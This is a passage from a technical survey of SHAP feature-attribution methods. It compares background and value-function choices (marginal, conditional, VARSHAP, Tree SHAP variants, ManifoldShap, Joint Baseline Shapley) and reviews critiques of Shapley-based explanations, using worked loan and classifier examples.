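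Changing the bandwidth can reverse the sign of an attribution. In a model of bicycle rentals, marginal SHAP gave temperature a positive attribution on an unusually hot day, while Neighbourhood SHAP with a narrow bandwidth gave it a negative one. Rentals generally rise with temperature (a correlation of 0.47), but among days about as hot as this one the correlation was −0.08. This is weak support for the idea that extra heat discourages cycling once it is already hot.

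When features depend on one another, these weights can give a nonzero attribution to a feature the model ignores. The weights are based only on the missing features, so they change when any feature becomes known. In the loan example with σ = 1, the average score of the weighted background is 1.57 when both features are missing and 1.33 when only income is missing. Savings, which the model ignores, therefore get an attribution of −0.12, and income gets 0.55. An analyst can avoid this by weighting each row once, using all its features, and keeping that weight for every coalition. Income then gets 0.43 and savings get 0.

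### VARSHAP: local changes in variance

In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) regard the influence of distant cases as a flaw in SHAP. In their case study, a model predicts an outcome for three groups of patients from two measurements. They explain the prediction for a patient at the centre of group A, where both measurements are zero. They then change the rule for group C, which is far away and contains 5,000 of the 11,000 training patients, without changing the model's behaviour around the explained patient.

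SHAP gave both measurements positive attributions before the change, but gave the second a negative attribution afterwards. This happened both with neural networks and with models that followed the rules exactly, so errors in training do not explain it.

This result is expected when the comparison is with the average patient, because the change altered the average patient's prediction. The result would mislead a doctor who wanted to know how this patient's prediction responds to small changes. But someone asking why this patient differs from the others should expect a new rule for almost half of them to affect the answer.

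VARSHAP replaces the background data with random noise centred on the explained input. With this background, ordinary SHAP would give every feature in a linear model an attribution of zero, because the background mean would equal the explained input. Gajewski and colleagues therefore define v(S) as the variance of the model's output when the missing features vary, and credit each feature by how much that variance falls when the feature's value becomes known.

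In the case study, both local explanations, VARSHAP and LIME (a method that fits a simple model around the explained input), stayed nearly constant when group C changed. But VARSHAP measures sensitivity, so its attributions don't show whether an applicant's income helped or hurt them. In a linear model, a feature with coefficient β gets −β² times the variance of its noise, whether β is positive or negative. For the bank's model, income would get the same attribution for every applicant.

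Gajewski and colleagues also ranked the methods on nine kinds of test, using images of digits, wine data and medical data. The best versions of VARSHAP had an average rank of 3.39, compared with 3.74 for Kernel SHAP with sampled data and 4.86 for Kernel SHAP with a baseline of zero. Some tests give better scores to explanations that change little between similar inputs, which favours VARSHAP because it gives all inputs to a linear model the same explanation. Kernel SHAP with sampled data came first on several tests of whether the highlighted features affect the prediction.

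### Local backgrounds in a chaotic system

In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) changed the background without changing the quantity being explained. They trained a neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that are a standard example of chaos. The system's state, given by x, y and z, circles within one of two lobes and sometimes crosses to the other. Near the crossing region, a tiny difference in the state can determine which lobe it enters next.

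Higgs and colleagues first used the system's mean state as the baseline, and SHAP ranked y as by far the most important input. They then used real states within a fixed distance of each explained state. The importance maps now resembled those from the network's gradients, with x and y mattering most near the crossing region. A local background measures how the forecast depends on small, realistic departures from the current state, which is nearly what the gradient measures. Higgs and colleagues do not present either background as better.

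They also describe a 2023 climate study by Mamalakis and colleagues, in which a network predicted temperature from a map for the year 2022. Three baselines gave three different explanations:

- An all-zero map showed why the prediction was 15.4°C and not 0°C, and highlighted the tropics and subtropics.
- The average for 1850–1880 showed why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans.
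- The map for 2025 showed why 2022 was 0.3°C cooler, and produced only small attributions.

A climate scientist could reasonably ask any of these questions. The zero baseline is the least natural because 0°C has no special meaning for the planet's temperature.

### Replacing pixels and words

For images and text, analysts often look for a neutral reference that carries no information. Merrick and Taly mention an all-black image and an empty string as common choices, and Sarpong and Commey add blurred images and paraphrased sentences. Each reference makes a different comparison and can treat something meaningful as absent.

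| Replacement | What the attributions explain | What can pass for absence |
|---|---|---|
| Black pixels | The difference from a black image | Dark objects |
| Mean pixels | The difference from an average image | Objects of average colour |
| Blurred pixels | The effect of fine detail | Large shapes and colours that survive blurring |
| Generated pixels | The difference from plausible alternatives | A likely guess at the hidden content |
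| Deleted words | The difference from shorter texts | A change in grammar or meaning |
| Mask symbols | The difference from a text with gaps | A symbol that has its own effect on the model |
| A paraphrase | The effect of the wording | The meaning that both versions share |

With a black baseline, Baseline Shapley gives zero attribution to any pixel that is already black, even if that pixel matters to the prediction. In a photograph of a black cat on snow, the cat's pixels get zero and the snow gets all the attribution. The same problem occurs with handwritten digits, where black means no ink. The gaps on the left of a 3 distinguish it from an 8, but a black baseline gives them no attribution.

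Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explained images that a network had classified as 8s, using a contrast group of 100 images of 3s and 8s as the background. Neighbourhood weights favoured background images with similar strokes, which concentrated the attributions near the lines of the digit and made the explanations look sharper. However, when the team altered the highlighted pixels to make the network favour a 3, the improvement over the unweighted version was not statistically significant.

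Filling the hidden parts of a photograph with pixels generated from the visible parts is conditional SHAP applied to an image. This avoids black patches, but the explanation then depends on the assumptions of the program that generates the pixels. If most of a car is visible, the program will probably replace a hidden wheel with another wheel. The prediction then barely changes, so the wheel gets little credit in that coalition.

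Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Deleting the token "not" from "the film was not good" leaves a sentence with the opposite meaning. The change in the prediction therefore reflects the difference between two complete opinions, rather than what the model would predict without information about whether "not" was there. Replacing the word with a mask symbol comes closer to representing this uncertainty if the model was trained on texts with masked words. Otherwise, the symbol is an unfamiliar token.

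SHAP explains a single number, so applying it to a model that writes long answers also requires choosing that number. An analyst could use the log-probability of the original answer and measure how it changes when parts of the prompt are removed. Removing a few words may make the prompt ungrammatical, which could lower the answer's probability for reasons that have little to do with what those words meant. Removing whole sentences reduces this risk but gives a coarser explanation.

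### The objection to free choice

An analyst who can choose any reference can choose one that produces the attributions they want. A bank could give income in the loan example any attribution it liked, since 2 × (1 − r) takes every value as r varies. It could also reduce the attribution for age to zero by using a baseline with the applicant's age. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that selecting a baseline is a burden on the user and that sometimes no single choice is compelling. They suggest averaging over random baselines, but the analyst still has to choose the population to draw them from.

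Those who defend a free choice of reference reply that the reference is part of the question being asked. Merrick and Taly want users to specify it, Sarpong and Commey want studies to report it, and Higgs and colleagues want studies to justify it as well. In their view, a default such as the training set is also a choice, and a worse one if nobody notices it. An income attribution of −1 "compared with approved applicants" is specific enough for another analyst to check.

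This answers the objection that the attributions are arbitrary, but only partly addresses the concern that a bank could choose a reference because it gives convenient results. The bank could try ten other references before settling on one and reporting it honestly. Applicants usually cannot see the background data, which Albini and colleagues point out people need to interpret the attributions properly. For decisions that matter, the bank should therefore fix the reference before computing any explanations, and an auditor should be able to substitute another.

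## Versions between marginal and conditional SHAP

Path-dependent Tree SHAP, which can explain tree models without background data, is partly marginal and partly conditional. Many people have used it without deliberately choosing it. Researchers have since combined the two approaches on purpose.

### Path-dependent Tree SHAP

A decision tree asks a series of questions about an input, such as whether income is above a threshold, until it reaches a leaf that holds the prediction. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced a rule for calculating v(S) inside such a tree:

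- If a question concerns a known feature, follow the branch that the explained input takes.
- If it concerns a missing feature, follow both branches and average the results, weighting each branch by the share of training rows that went down it.

Suppose a bank trained a decision tree on 100 applicants. Of these, 40 had high income and high savings, 40 had low income and low savings, 10 had high income but low savings, and 10 had low income but high savings. The tree outputs 1 if both are high and 0 otherwise. It splits on income first, then on savings only if income is high. We want to explain its output for an applicant with high income and high savings.

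If only income is known, the rule follows the high-income branch, where 40 of the 50 training rows had high savings, so v(income) is 0.8. If only savings are known, half the weight goes to the low-income leaf, which outputs 0. The other half goes to the high-income branch, where the applicant's high savings lead to an output of 1, so v(savings) is 0.5.

| | Path-dependent | Marginal | Conditional |
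|---|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| v(income) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| v(savings) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of income | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Attribution of savings | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The 2018 paper presented the rule as an estimate of the conditional expectation, but in this example it matches that expectation only when income is the known feature. The tree splits on income before savings, so the savings counts come only from high-income applicants, while the income counts come from all applicants regardless of savings. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) attributes this "path dependency problem" to an implicit assumption that the features a tree splits on are independent of the others.

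Mixing the two definitions can give a result that lies outside the range between them. In this example, marginal and conditional SHAP both give income and savings equal credit, but the path-dependent rule gives income three times as much as savings, only because the tree splits on income first. In practice, the rule's results are often closer to those of marginal SHAP, as in the ten-feature simulation by Aas and colleagues and the drug-use test by Frye and colleagues.

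If every tree in a model uses only one feature and the training data serve as background, path-dependent and marginal attributions are identical, however strongly the features are correlated. Sarpong and Commey's claim that the two differ whenever features are correlated is therefore slightly too strong.

### Two trees that compute the same function

The bank could build another tree that splits on savings first and gives every applicant the same output as before. The path-dependent attributions would then be 0.15 for income and 0.45 for savings.

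Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, give an example in which training could plausibly produce either tree. The output is 2.03 if x₂ is negative. If x₂ is positive, the output is 1 for negative x₁ and 2 for positive x₁. They set the share of the data in each region so that splitting first on x₁ or on x₂ is almost equally good by the usual criteria for growing trees. For the 27% of inputs with an output of 1, their numbers give these attributions:

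| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree splits on x₂ first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on x₁ first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

The feature with the larger effect changes from x₁ to x₂, although the model's predictions do not change. More training data would not fix this, because the path-dependent rule does not converge to either marginal or conditional SHAP. This seems a serious problem for a lender that has to tell a rejected applicant the main reason for the decision, since that reason could depend on a nearly arbitrary choice made during training.

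### The interventional option and software defaults

*From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of Tree SHAP that computes exact marginal SHAP values relative to a given background dataset. It replaces the sum over all coalitions with calculations for each leaf, which makes exact values practical to compute even with many features.

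One advantage claimed for Tree SHAP is that features joined by AND get equal credit wherever they appear in the tree. The bank's tree is an AND of two features, and the interventional option gives them 0.3 each. The path-dependent rule gives them unequal credit, so the claim needs qualifying when features are correlated.

The interventional option takes longer as the background grows, and SHAP's documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 rows. A small background makes the attributions noisier, and according to Filom and colleagues, the variance of the error is inversely proportional to the number of rows. Their method avoids this tradeoff for models such as CatBoost, whose trees use the same split in every branch at a given depth. The leaves of such a tree form a complete grid, and the training counts stored in them are enough to compute marginal SHAP with the whole training set as background.

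SHAP's "auto" default, introduced in release 0.47, uses the interventional version if the user passes background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. Older documentation listed "interventional" as the default, but SHAP still switched to the path-dependent version when there was no background data. For the bank's applicant, leaving out the background data therefore changes the attributions from 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.45 and 0.15. The tree explainer in shapiq, another Python package, uses the path-dependent version unless the user selects the interventional one.

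The choice also limits what a user can explain. In SHAP, only the interventional version can attribute a tree model's predicted probability or its loss. The path-dependent version can explain only the raw output, which for many classifiers is the log-odds.

### ManifoldShap: discarding unrealistic inputs

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, keep marginal SHAP's way of filling in missing features but discard off-distribution inputs. Their value function is

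v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z ]

where Z is a region of realistic inputs, often called the data manifold. If do() applies to the model's inputs, as Janzing and colleagues propose, the calculation is simple. The analyst splices the known values into each background row, drops any result outside Z, and averages the model's outputs over the rest.

Linearity still holds, and the attributions still add up to the prediction minus the base value, but the base value is now the average prediction within Z. Because of the restriction to Z, if two models differ by at most δ inside Z, their values of v(S) differ by at most δ for every S, however the models behave outside Z. Of the distributions for the missing values that guarantee this, ManifoldShap uses one that is as close as possible to the interventional distribution.

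The dummy property does not generally survive. Suppose the bank replaces its tree with a model that outputs 1 for high income and ignores savings. Let Z exclude the two mixed groups, each of which makes up 10% of applicants. If savings are known to be high, the only remaining combination has high income, so v(savings) is 1. For an applicant with high income and high savings, the attributions are:

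| | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| ManifoldShap | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Here ManifoldShap gives the unused feature even more credit than conditional SHAP does. Taufiq and colleagues prove that an unused feature gets zero credit if it doesn't affect which inputs are in Z. Otherwise, they argue, some credit is reasonable, because a model that equals f inside Z and zero outside it would use that feature yet match f on realistic inputs. Taufiq and colleagues criticise conditional SHAP for crediting unused features, but its defenders can make much the same argument.

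In the main simulation for ManifoldShap, two normally distributed features had a correlation of 0.85, and the original model output the first feature. An altered model also added five times the second feature, but only outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. Both models had zero test error. Marginal SHAP gave the second feature the larger attribution for none of 500 inputs with the original model and for more than half with the altered one. With ManifoldShap, the share rose from 4% to about 10%. Conditional SHAP ranked the second feature first for more than 30% of inputs even with the original model. However, the simulation treats the original model's marginal attributions as the truth, so it counts any credit a feature receives because of correlation as an error.

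One test used criminal-justice records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. The classifier relied only on race for inputs inside Z, and outside Z it switched to two invented columns correlated with race. Under marginal and conditional SHAP, the invented columns ranked first for more defendants than race did. Under ManifoldShap, race ranked first for most of the 500 defendants tested, and the invented columns ranked first for none.

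This was close to the best case for ManifoldShap, because the same region Z defined both the explanation and where the classifier switched. An auditor would have to estimate the region without knowing where a developer had altered the model. The method also doesn't protect against changes inside the region it uses.

The user therefore has to choose Z carefully. One approach is to estimate the data's probability density and keep inputs whose density exceeds a threshold ε. Typical densities vary greatly between datasets, so Taufiq and colleagues choose a share of the data to keep, such as 99%, and use held-out rows to find the threshold that keeps that share. For the Florida data, they instead trained a classifier to tell real rows from artificially altered ones.

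Lowering ε brings the results closer to marginal SHAP, while raising it gives more protection but makes the attributions depend more on correlations. In one test, the model ignored the second feature, which closely followed the sine of the first. That feature's attributions were zero when Z included everything, but were not centred on zero when Z kept only 80% of the data. In another test, two features had a correlation of 0.99, and ManifoldShap behaved much like conditional SHAP even though Z kept 99% of the data. When features are that closely related, few unusual combinations remain to be averaged, so ManifoldShap offers little compromise in the cases where marginal and conditional SHAP disagree most.

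### Joint Baseline Shapley: weighting outputs by density

Instead of discarding rare inputs, an analyst can give them less weight. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, propose

v(S) = f( x_S, x′_R ) × p( x_S, x′_R )

where x′ is a baseline and p is the probability density of the combined input. This is Baseline Shapley applied to f × p instead of f. A randomised version averages over many baselines.

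Yeh and colleagues prove that this is the only value function that meets a set of conditions on both the model and the density. One condition is robustness, which means that if the difference between two models, multiplied by the density, is at most ε, their values of v(S) may differ by at most a fixed multiple of ε. Another is a weaker dummy property, under which a feature gets zero attribution if it affects neither the model's output nor the density. The theorem also requires v(S) to be linear in the density, which is hard to justify if the goal is only to explain the model.

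The main drawback is that the attributions add up to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′) instead of a difference in predictions. For the bank's model that ignores savings, suppose the baseline is an applicant with low income and low savings, and each group's density is its share of applicants. Income then gets 0.25 and savings get 0.15, which add up to 0.4 although the prediction is 1 and the baseline's prediction is 0. Savings get credit because high income is more common with high savings than with low savings.

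Taufiq and colleagues found a more extreme example. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal features, and let f = exp(x₁²/2). The density p contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels the model's output, so f × p depends only on x₂. The method therefore gives x₁ no attribution and gives all of it to x₂, which the model doesn't use. This seems a decisive objection to using the method to explain f alone.

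Joint Baseline Shapley does better on robustness. Yeh and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, after adding a bias related to sex. They then retrained the network to reverse its dependence on sex for unusual inputs, while keeping more than 99% of its test predictions the same. The average attribution for sex became negative under marginal SHAP and Baseline Shapley and fell by more than half under two estimates of conditional SHAP. Under Joint Baseline Shapley, it fell only slightly.

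Their image test shows what the method gives up. They removed the pixels with the highest attributions from photographs and measured how quickly two quantities fell. The table shows the area under each curve, where lower is better:

| Method | Model output × density | Model output |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Baseline Shapley | 0.207 | 0.549 |
| Baseline Shapley | 0.270 | 0.504 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.348 | 0.556 |

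Joint Baseline Shapley was best at finding pixels that affected the product, but ordinary Baseline Shapley was better at finding those that affected the prediction.

The user must choose a baseline and a way to estimate the density. Yeh and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish real inputs from spliced ones and converted its output c into a density proportional to c/(1 − c). This took 74 seconds for the photographs, compared with 2,976 seconds to train a network that estimates conditional SHAP. In the census test, they limited c to between 0.01 and 0.99 to keep the calculation stable, so no input could be treated as more than about 9,800 times as likely as another.

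A better density estimate may not make the attributions more useful. Taufiq and colleagues simulated data with 50 strongly correlated features, in which one feature determined the model's output for 99.9% of the data. The randomised version of Joint Baseline Shapley ranked that feature first for only 13% of inputs even with the exact density, compared with 81% for ManifoldShap. Density also depends on how a feature is recorded. Replacing income with its logarithm changes which applicants have the highest density, and so can change the attributions under either method even if the model's predictions stay the same.

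### Reporting model effects and dependence separately

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) keeps conditional SHAP's attributions but splits each into two parts. The paper motivates this by applying the same model, which uses one feature and ignores a correlated one, in two settings. In the first, a defendant may want to know that a model predicting reoffending does not use race. In the second, a patient may want to know that obesity is related to a heart-attack prediction through heart rate, even if the model uses only heart rate.

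Suppose the features in S are already known and feature i becomes known next. Write X_R for the features that are still missing. The change in v is the sum of

interventional part = E[ f(x_S, xᵢ, X_R) | x_S ] − E[ f(X) | x_S ]

dependent part = E[ f(x_S, xᵢ, X_R) | x_S, xᵢ ] − E[ f(x_S, xᵢ, X_R) | x_S ]

The interventional part changes the model's input i without updating the other missing features, and the dependent part then updates them to fit the new value. Averaging each part over all feature orderings gives two numbers per feature. Heskes and colleagues divided causal Shapley values similarly, but this version uses observed correlations and needs no causal graph.

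In the original loan example, where f = 2 × income and the correlation is 0.8, the result is:

| | Interventional part | Dependent part | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Savings | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The interventional part always satisfies the dummy property, so the reader can see that the model does not use savings. The two parts together add up to the prediction minus the base value, but neither does alone. The interventional part gives income less credit than marginal SHAP, which assigns it 2, because when savings are already known, the method compares the applicant's income with the income expected for those savings.

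Michiels and colleagues tested the interventional part on Boston house prices. For 200 towns, they took the features that lowered a linear model's predicted price the most, set them to their average values and measured how much the prediction rose. Marginal SHAP produced the largest increases, followed by the interventional part and then conditional SHAP. When they instead set the features to their expected values given the town's unchanged features, the interventional part produced the largest increases. As they acknowledge, both results follow from the formulas for linear models, so the test confirms the algebra but does not show which explanation is more useful. A random forest gave similar but smaller differences.

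Splitting the attribution can reveal opposing effects. In a random forest that predicted Algerian forest fires from four weather features, the amount of rain had a correlation of −0.88 with the interventional part of its attribution and 0.75 with the dependent part. A single attribution would combine these effects and could make rain look less important to the model than it was.

The dependent part is easy to misread as a causal effect. Michiels and colleagues suggest that their patient could lower the predicted risk by losing weight, since this might reduce heart rate. But the method would give obesity the same dependent part if an unmeasured illness caused both obesity and a high heart rate, in which case losing weight might not help.

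The user must also estimate how the features depend on one another, as for conditional SHAP. Michiels and colleagues used a Gaussian distribution for the housing data and a Gaussian copula for the fire data. The split needs extra computation because Kernel SHAP's regression cannot produce the two parts, so the software has to sample orderings of the features instead. Michiels and colleagues recommend marginal SHAP if an analyst cannot estimate the dependence reasonably well or cares only about the effects of changing the model's inputs.

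## The case against relying on any version

Some critics doubt that any version of SHAP gives people what they want from an explanation, whereas the disputes so far have mostly been about which version to use. Some of their objections apply even when all the value functions agree.

### A defect in each value function

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP a "catch-22". Marginal SHAP runs the model on inputs unlike any in its training data. In their example, a dataset contains x₁, x₂ and a third column equal to x₁ × x₂, and almost every spliced input breaks that equation. The attributions then depend on how the model extrapolates, which a developer can exploit to hide a bias.

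Conditional SHAP avoids such inputs, but its attributions depend on which columns the analyst counts as features. Suppose the bank's data contain the applicant's savings twice, in dollars and in euros. The model is still 2 × income and ignores both columns, and the applicant still has income and savings of 1. With a correlation of 0.8, the conditional attributions are:

| Savings columns | Income | All savings columns together |
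|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 1.45 |

Each extra copy of the savings column makes it more likely that one of them is added before income, so savings get more total credit even though the copies add no information. Kumar and colleagues worry about fairness audits in which one column is a sensitive attribute and another is a perfect stand-in for it. Two auditors could get different results for the same model because only one included the stand-in.

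Causal knowledge offers a partial repair. If the analyst knows that the euro column is computed from the dollar column, asymmetric Shapley values always add the dollar column before the euro column, and the euro column gets zero. The other attributions do not return to their original values if all the permitted orders count equally, although Kumar and colleagues think they do. Income comes first in only one of the three permitted orders, compared with one of two without the euro column, so the attributions are 0.93 for income and 1.07 for dollar savings. To restore the original values, the analyst would also have to decide where income belongs in the order. This supports Kumar and colleagues' broader complaint that causal repairs make the results sensitive to knowledge that users often lack.

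The usual reply to the catch-22 is that the versions suit different questions, and Chen and colleagues accordingly match the version to the application. That is a good reason to choose one version over another, but the chosen version still has its defect. The problem with the duplicate columns is simpler to fix, because treating them as a single player in the game restores the values 1.2 and 0.8. It is harder to decide what to do with two columns that are only 95% correlated.

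### Dividing a prediction that is not a sum

Kumar and colleagues also object to the Shapley formula itself. Suppose f = x₁ × x₂, where the features are independent and have a mean of zero. Marginal and conditional SHAP agree in this case because the features are independent. If either feature is missing, the average output is zero. So v(S), the average output when only the features in S are known, stays at zero until both are known, and the two features share the credit equally.

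For x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.5, the output is 5 and each feature gets 2.5. Yet raising x₁ by 1 would add only 0.5 to the output, while raising x₂ by 1 would add 10. The equal split is a reasonable explanation of why the output differs from its average, because removing either value would bring the expected output back to zero, but it doesn't help someone decide which feature to change.

Kumar and colleagues also argue that dividing credit among all the factors conflicts with how people explain things to each other. In an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has either of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, temperature is the better explanation, because the wings would have grown with only one of the mutations. The conflict is milder than it sounds, because Baseline Shapley gives temperature 2/3 of the credit and each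 mutation 1/6 when the baseline is a beetle with none of the three factors.

### The effect of changing a feature

People who receive a poor score usually want to know how to improve it. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with one feature, which can be income here:

f = 2 − (income − 1)²

Income is standardised and normally distributed, so the average score is 0. An applicant with an income of 1 scores 2, the highest score the model can give, and income gets an attribution of 2. Because this income is above average and its attribution is positive, the applicant might wrongly conclude that earning more would raise the score.

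Now compare this model with a second one, g = income / 2, for an applicant whose income is 2:

| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 0 |
| Score at income 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of income | 1 | 1 |
| Score at income 2.5 | −0.25 | 1.25 |

Two models, f and g, that use income as their only feature can give an applicant identical SHAP attributions, even though a raise would hurt the applicant under f and help under g. Switching between the marginal, conditional and causal versions of SHAP makes no difference here, because there is no second feature for them to treat differently.

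Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such pairs are easy to find. Their theorem has four main assumptions:

- The attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the background.
- If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The feature is continuous, and some of the background lies outside the neighbourhood of the explained input that the user is asking about.
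- The possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way inside that neighbourhood and follow straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

For any two ways a model might respond to the feature inside the neighbourhood, such as rising or falling, the theorem states that no rule based only on the attribution can be guaranteed to tell them apart better than random guessing. For example, if a rule recognises every rising model at least 70% of the time, it gets some falling models wrong at least 70% of the time.

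The proof uses the fact that an attribution compares the prediction with an average over the background, most of which may be far from the input being explained. One can therefore leave the model unchanged near that input and alter its predictions elsewhere until the attribution takes any desired value.

The theorem is about what a user can infer from an attribution, although Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no method can have a small set of desirable properties at once. It does not cover every version of SHAP, because conditional SHAP breaks the second assumption when features are dependent. In the original loan example, conditional SHAP gives savings an attribution of 0.8, although the model's function for savings is zero. This does little to defend conditional SHAP, since the example with f and g applies to it too.

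The guarantee fails in the worst case, but this doesn't show how well attributions work on ordinary models. In one test, Bilodeau and colleagues considered the simple models axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. For suitable backgrounds, the attribution at x = 1 had the opposite sign to the model's slope in 25% to 50% of the models.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test cases per dataset, they tested how well SHAP and other methods could identify whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and other methods that use only the model's behavior near the explained input did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but were also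 no better than guessing on images. The tabular tests used marginal SHAP, so they provide no direct evidence about the other versions.

SHAP's defenders can reply that these tests don't measure what SHAP is meant to report. Both f and g score the applicant 1 point above average, and the attribution of 1 reports that correctly. The theorem also applies only when some of the background lies outside the neighbourhood, so a different choice of reference can avoid it. If the bank's only reference is a customer with an income of 2.5, income gets an attribution of 1.25 under f and −0.25 under g, which distinguishes the two models.

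But then the bank has only run the model at an income of 2.5, and it could have reported that score directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach, in which the user states the question precisely and then queries the model until the answer is clear. The number of runs needed depends on the question. For example, they estimate that if a smooth model reacts to small changes in ten pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect the reaction more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

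The reply also depends on readers knowing which question an attribution answers. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. In its simulations, SHAP often got even the direction of a feature's effect wrong, even though the true relationship was linear. This can happen because, in the model f = 2 × income with a mean income of 0, an applicant with an income of −1 gets an attribution of −2, although more income always raises the score. Dividing the attribution by the feature's difference from its mean recovers the coefficient of 2. Ragodos and colleagues found that this correction helped, but they still recommend using such explanations only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means.

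### Features that cannot change the prediction

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, judge attributions against a definition of relevance from logic. They look for sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction regardless of the other features' values, and keep only the sets that would lose this guarantee if any feature were removed. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets.

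A classifier with three yes-or-no features outputs x₂ if x₁ is 1, and x₃ if x₁ is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), the first two values guarantee an output of 0, so x₃ is irrelevant. Its attribution is still 0.125, while x₁ gets −0.25 and x₂ gets −0.375.

In this case the irrelevant feature at least ranks last. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give a small regression model in which it ranks first:

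| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When explaining the input (1, 1), x₂ seems irrelevant because the output is 1 whenever x₁ is 1. Yet x₁ gets an attribution of 0 and x₂ gets 0.25. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, show that adjusting the outputs can make the attribution of x₂ arbitrarily large while that of x₁ stays at 0. They also describe a decision tree with four features in which both relevant features get 0 and both irrelevant ones get nonzero attributions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with arbitrarily many variables.

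All these examples use the average output over the missing features, with every combination of values equally likely. The features are therefore independent, and marginal and conditional SHAP agree. Using a single baseline does not reliably help either:

| Baseline | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0.25 |

The breakdown shows that x₁ gets an attribution of zero because its effects in two of the comparisons have opposite signs and cancel out in the average. Anyone who looked at the spread of attributions across references, as Merrick and Taly advise, would see that x₁ was important.

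The table also shows that x₂ is irrelevant only while x₁ stays at 1. When x₁ is 0, changing x₂ moves the output by 2, more than any other single change. SHAP compares the explained input with a population in which half the cases have x₁ = 0, so it is reasonable for x₂ to get some credit. The logical definition is about what is enough to guarantee this prediction, which is a different question and not obviously a better one. It also covers every combination of values, including those that never occur in real data, much as marginal SHAP does.

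For numerical outputs, relevance also depends on how far an output can move and still count as unchanged. Létoffé and colleagues allow a change of at most 0.5. The output for (0, 1) differs from the explained prediction by exactly 0.5, so it counts as unchanged. This means x₂ = 1 is enough to guarantee the prediction, which makes x₂ relevant and contradicts their conclusion. Their conclusion requires a threshold slightly below 0.5.

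### Repairing the value function

In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva proposed replacing Shapley values with a measure based on listing all the irreducible sets. Their later work with Létoffé keeps the Shapley formula and attributes the problem to the value function. Their preferred replacement for that function sets v(S) to 1 if knowing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. A feature's attribution is then zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant, which rules out the counterexamples by construction.

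In the regression model above, the repaired attributions depend on the threshold as follows:

| Largest change that counts as no change | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| From 0.5 to just below 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 or more | 0 | 0 |

The repair removes much of what people use SHAP for. Its attributions are never negative, so an applicant cannot tell whether income helped or hurt. They add up to 1, or to 0 if the prediction never counts as changed, rather than to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score.

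The repaired attributions are also harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard for some classifiers whose ordinary attributions can be computed quickly, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case. The 2025 paper therefore proposes a way to estimate them.

A repair that needs less computation defines v(S) as the share of outputs that count as unchanged, which existing SHAP software can estimate with little extra work. Létoffé and colleagues tried it on six small decision trees. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the repaired version never did. The trees came from their own earlier counterexamples, so 43 in 112 is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. The repair cannot remove every counterexample, because when a yes-or-no classifier outputs 1, the share of unchanged outputs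 equals the average output and the attributions are the same as ordinary SHAP's.

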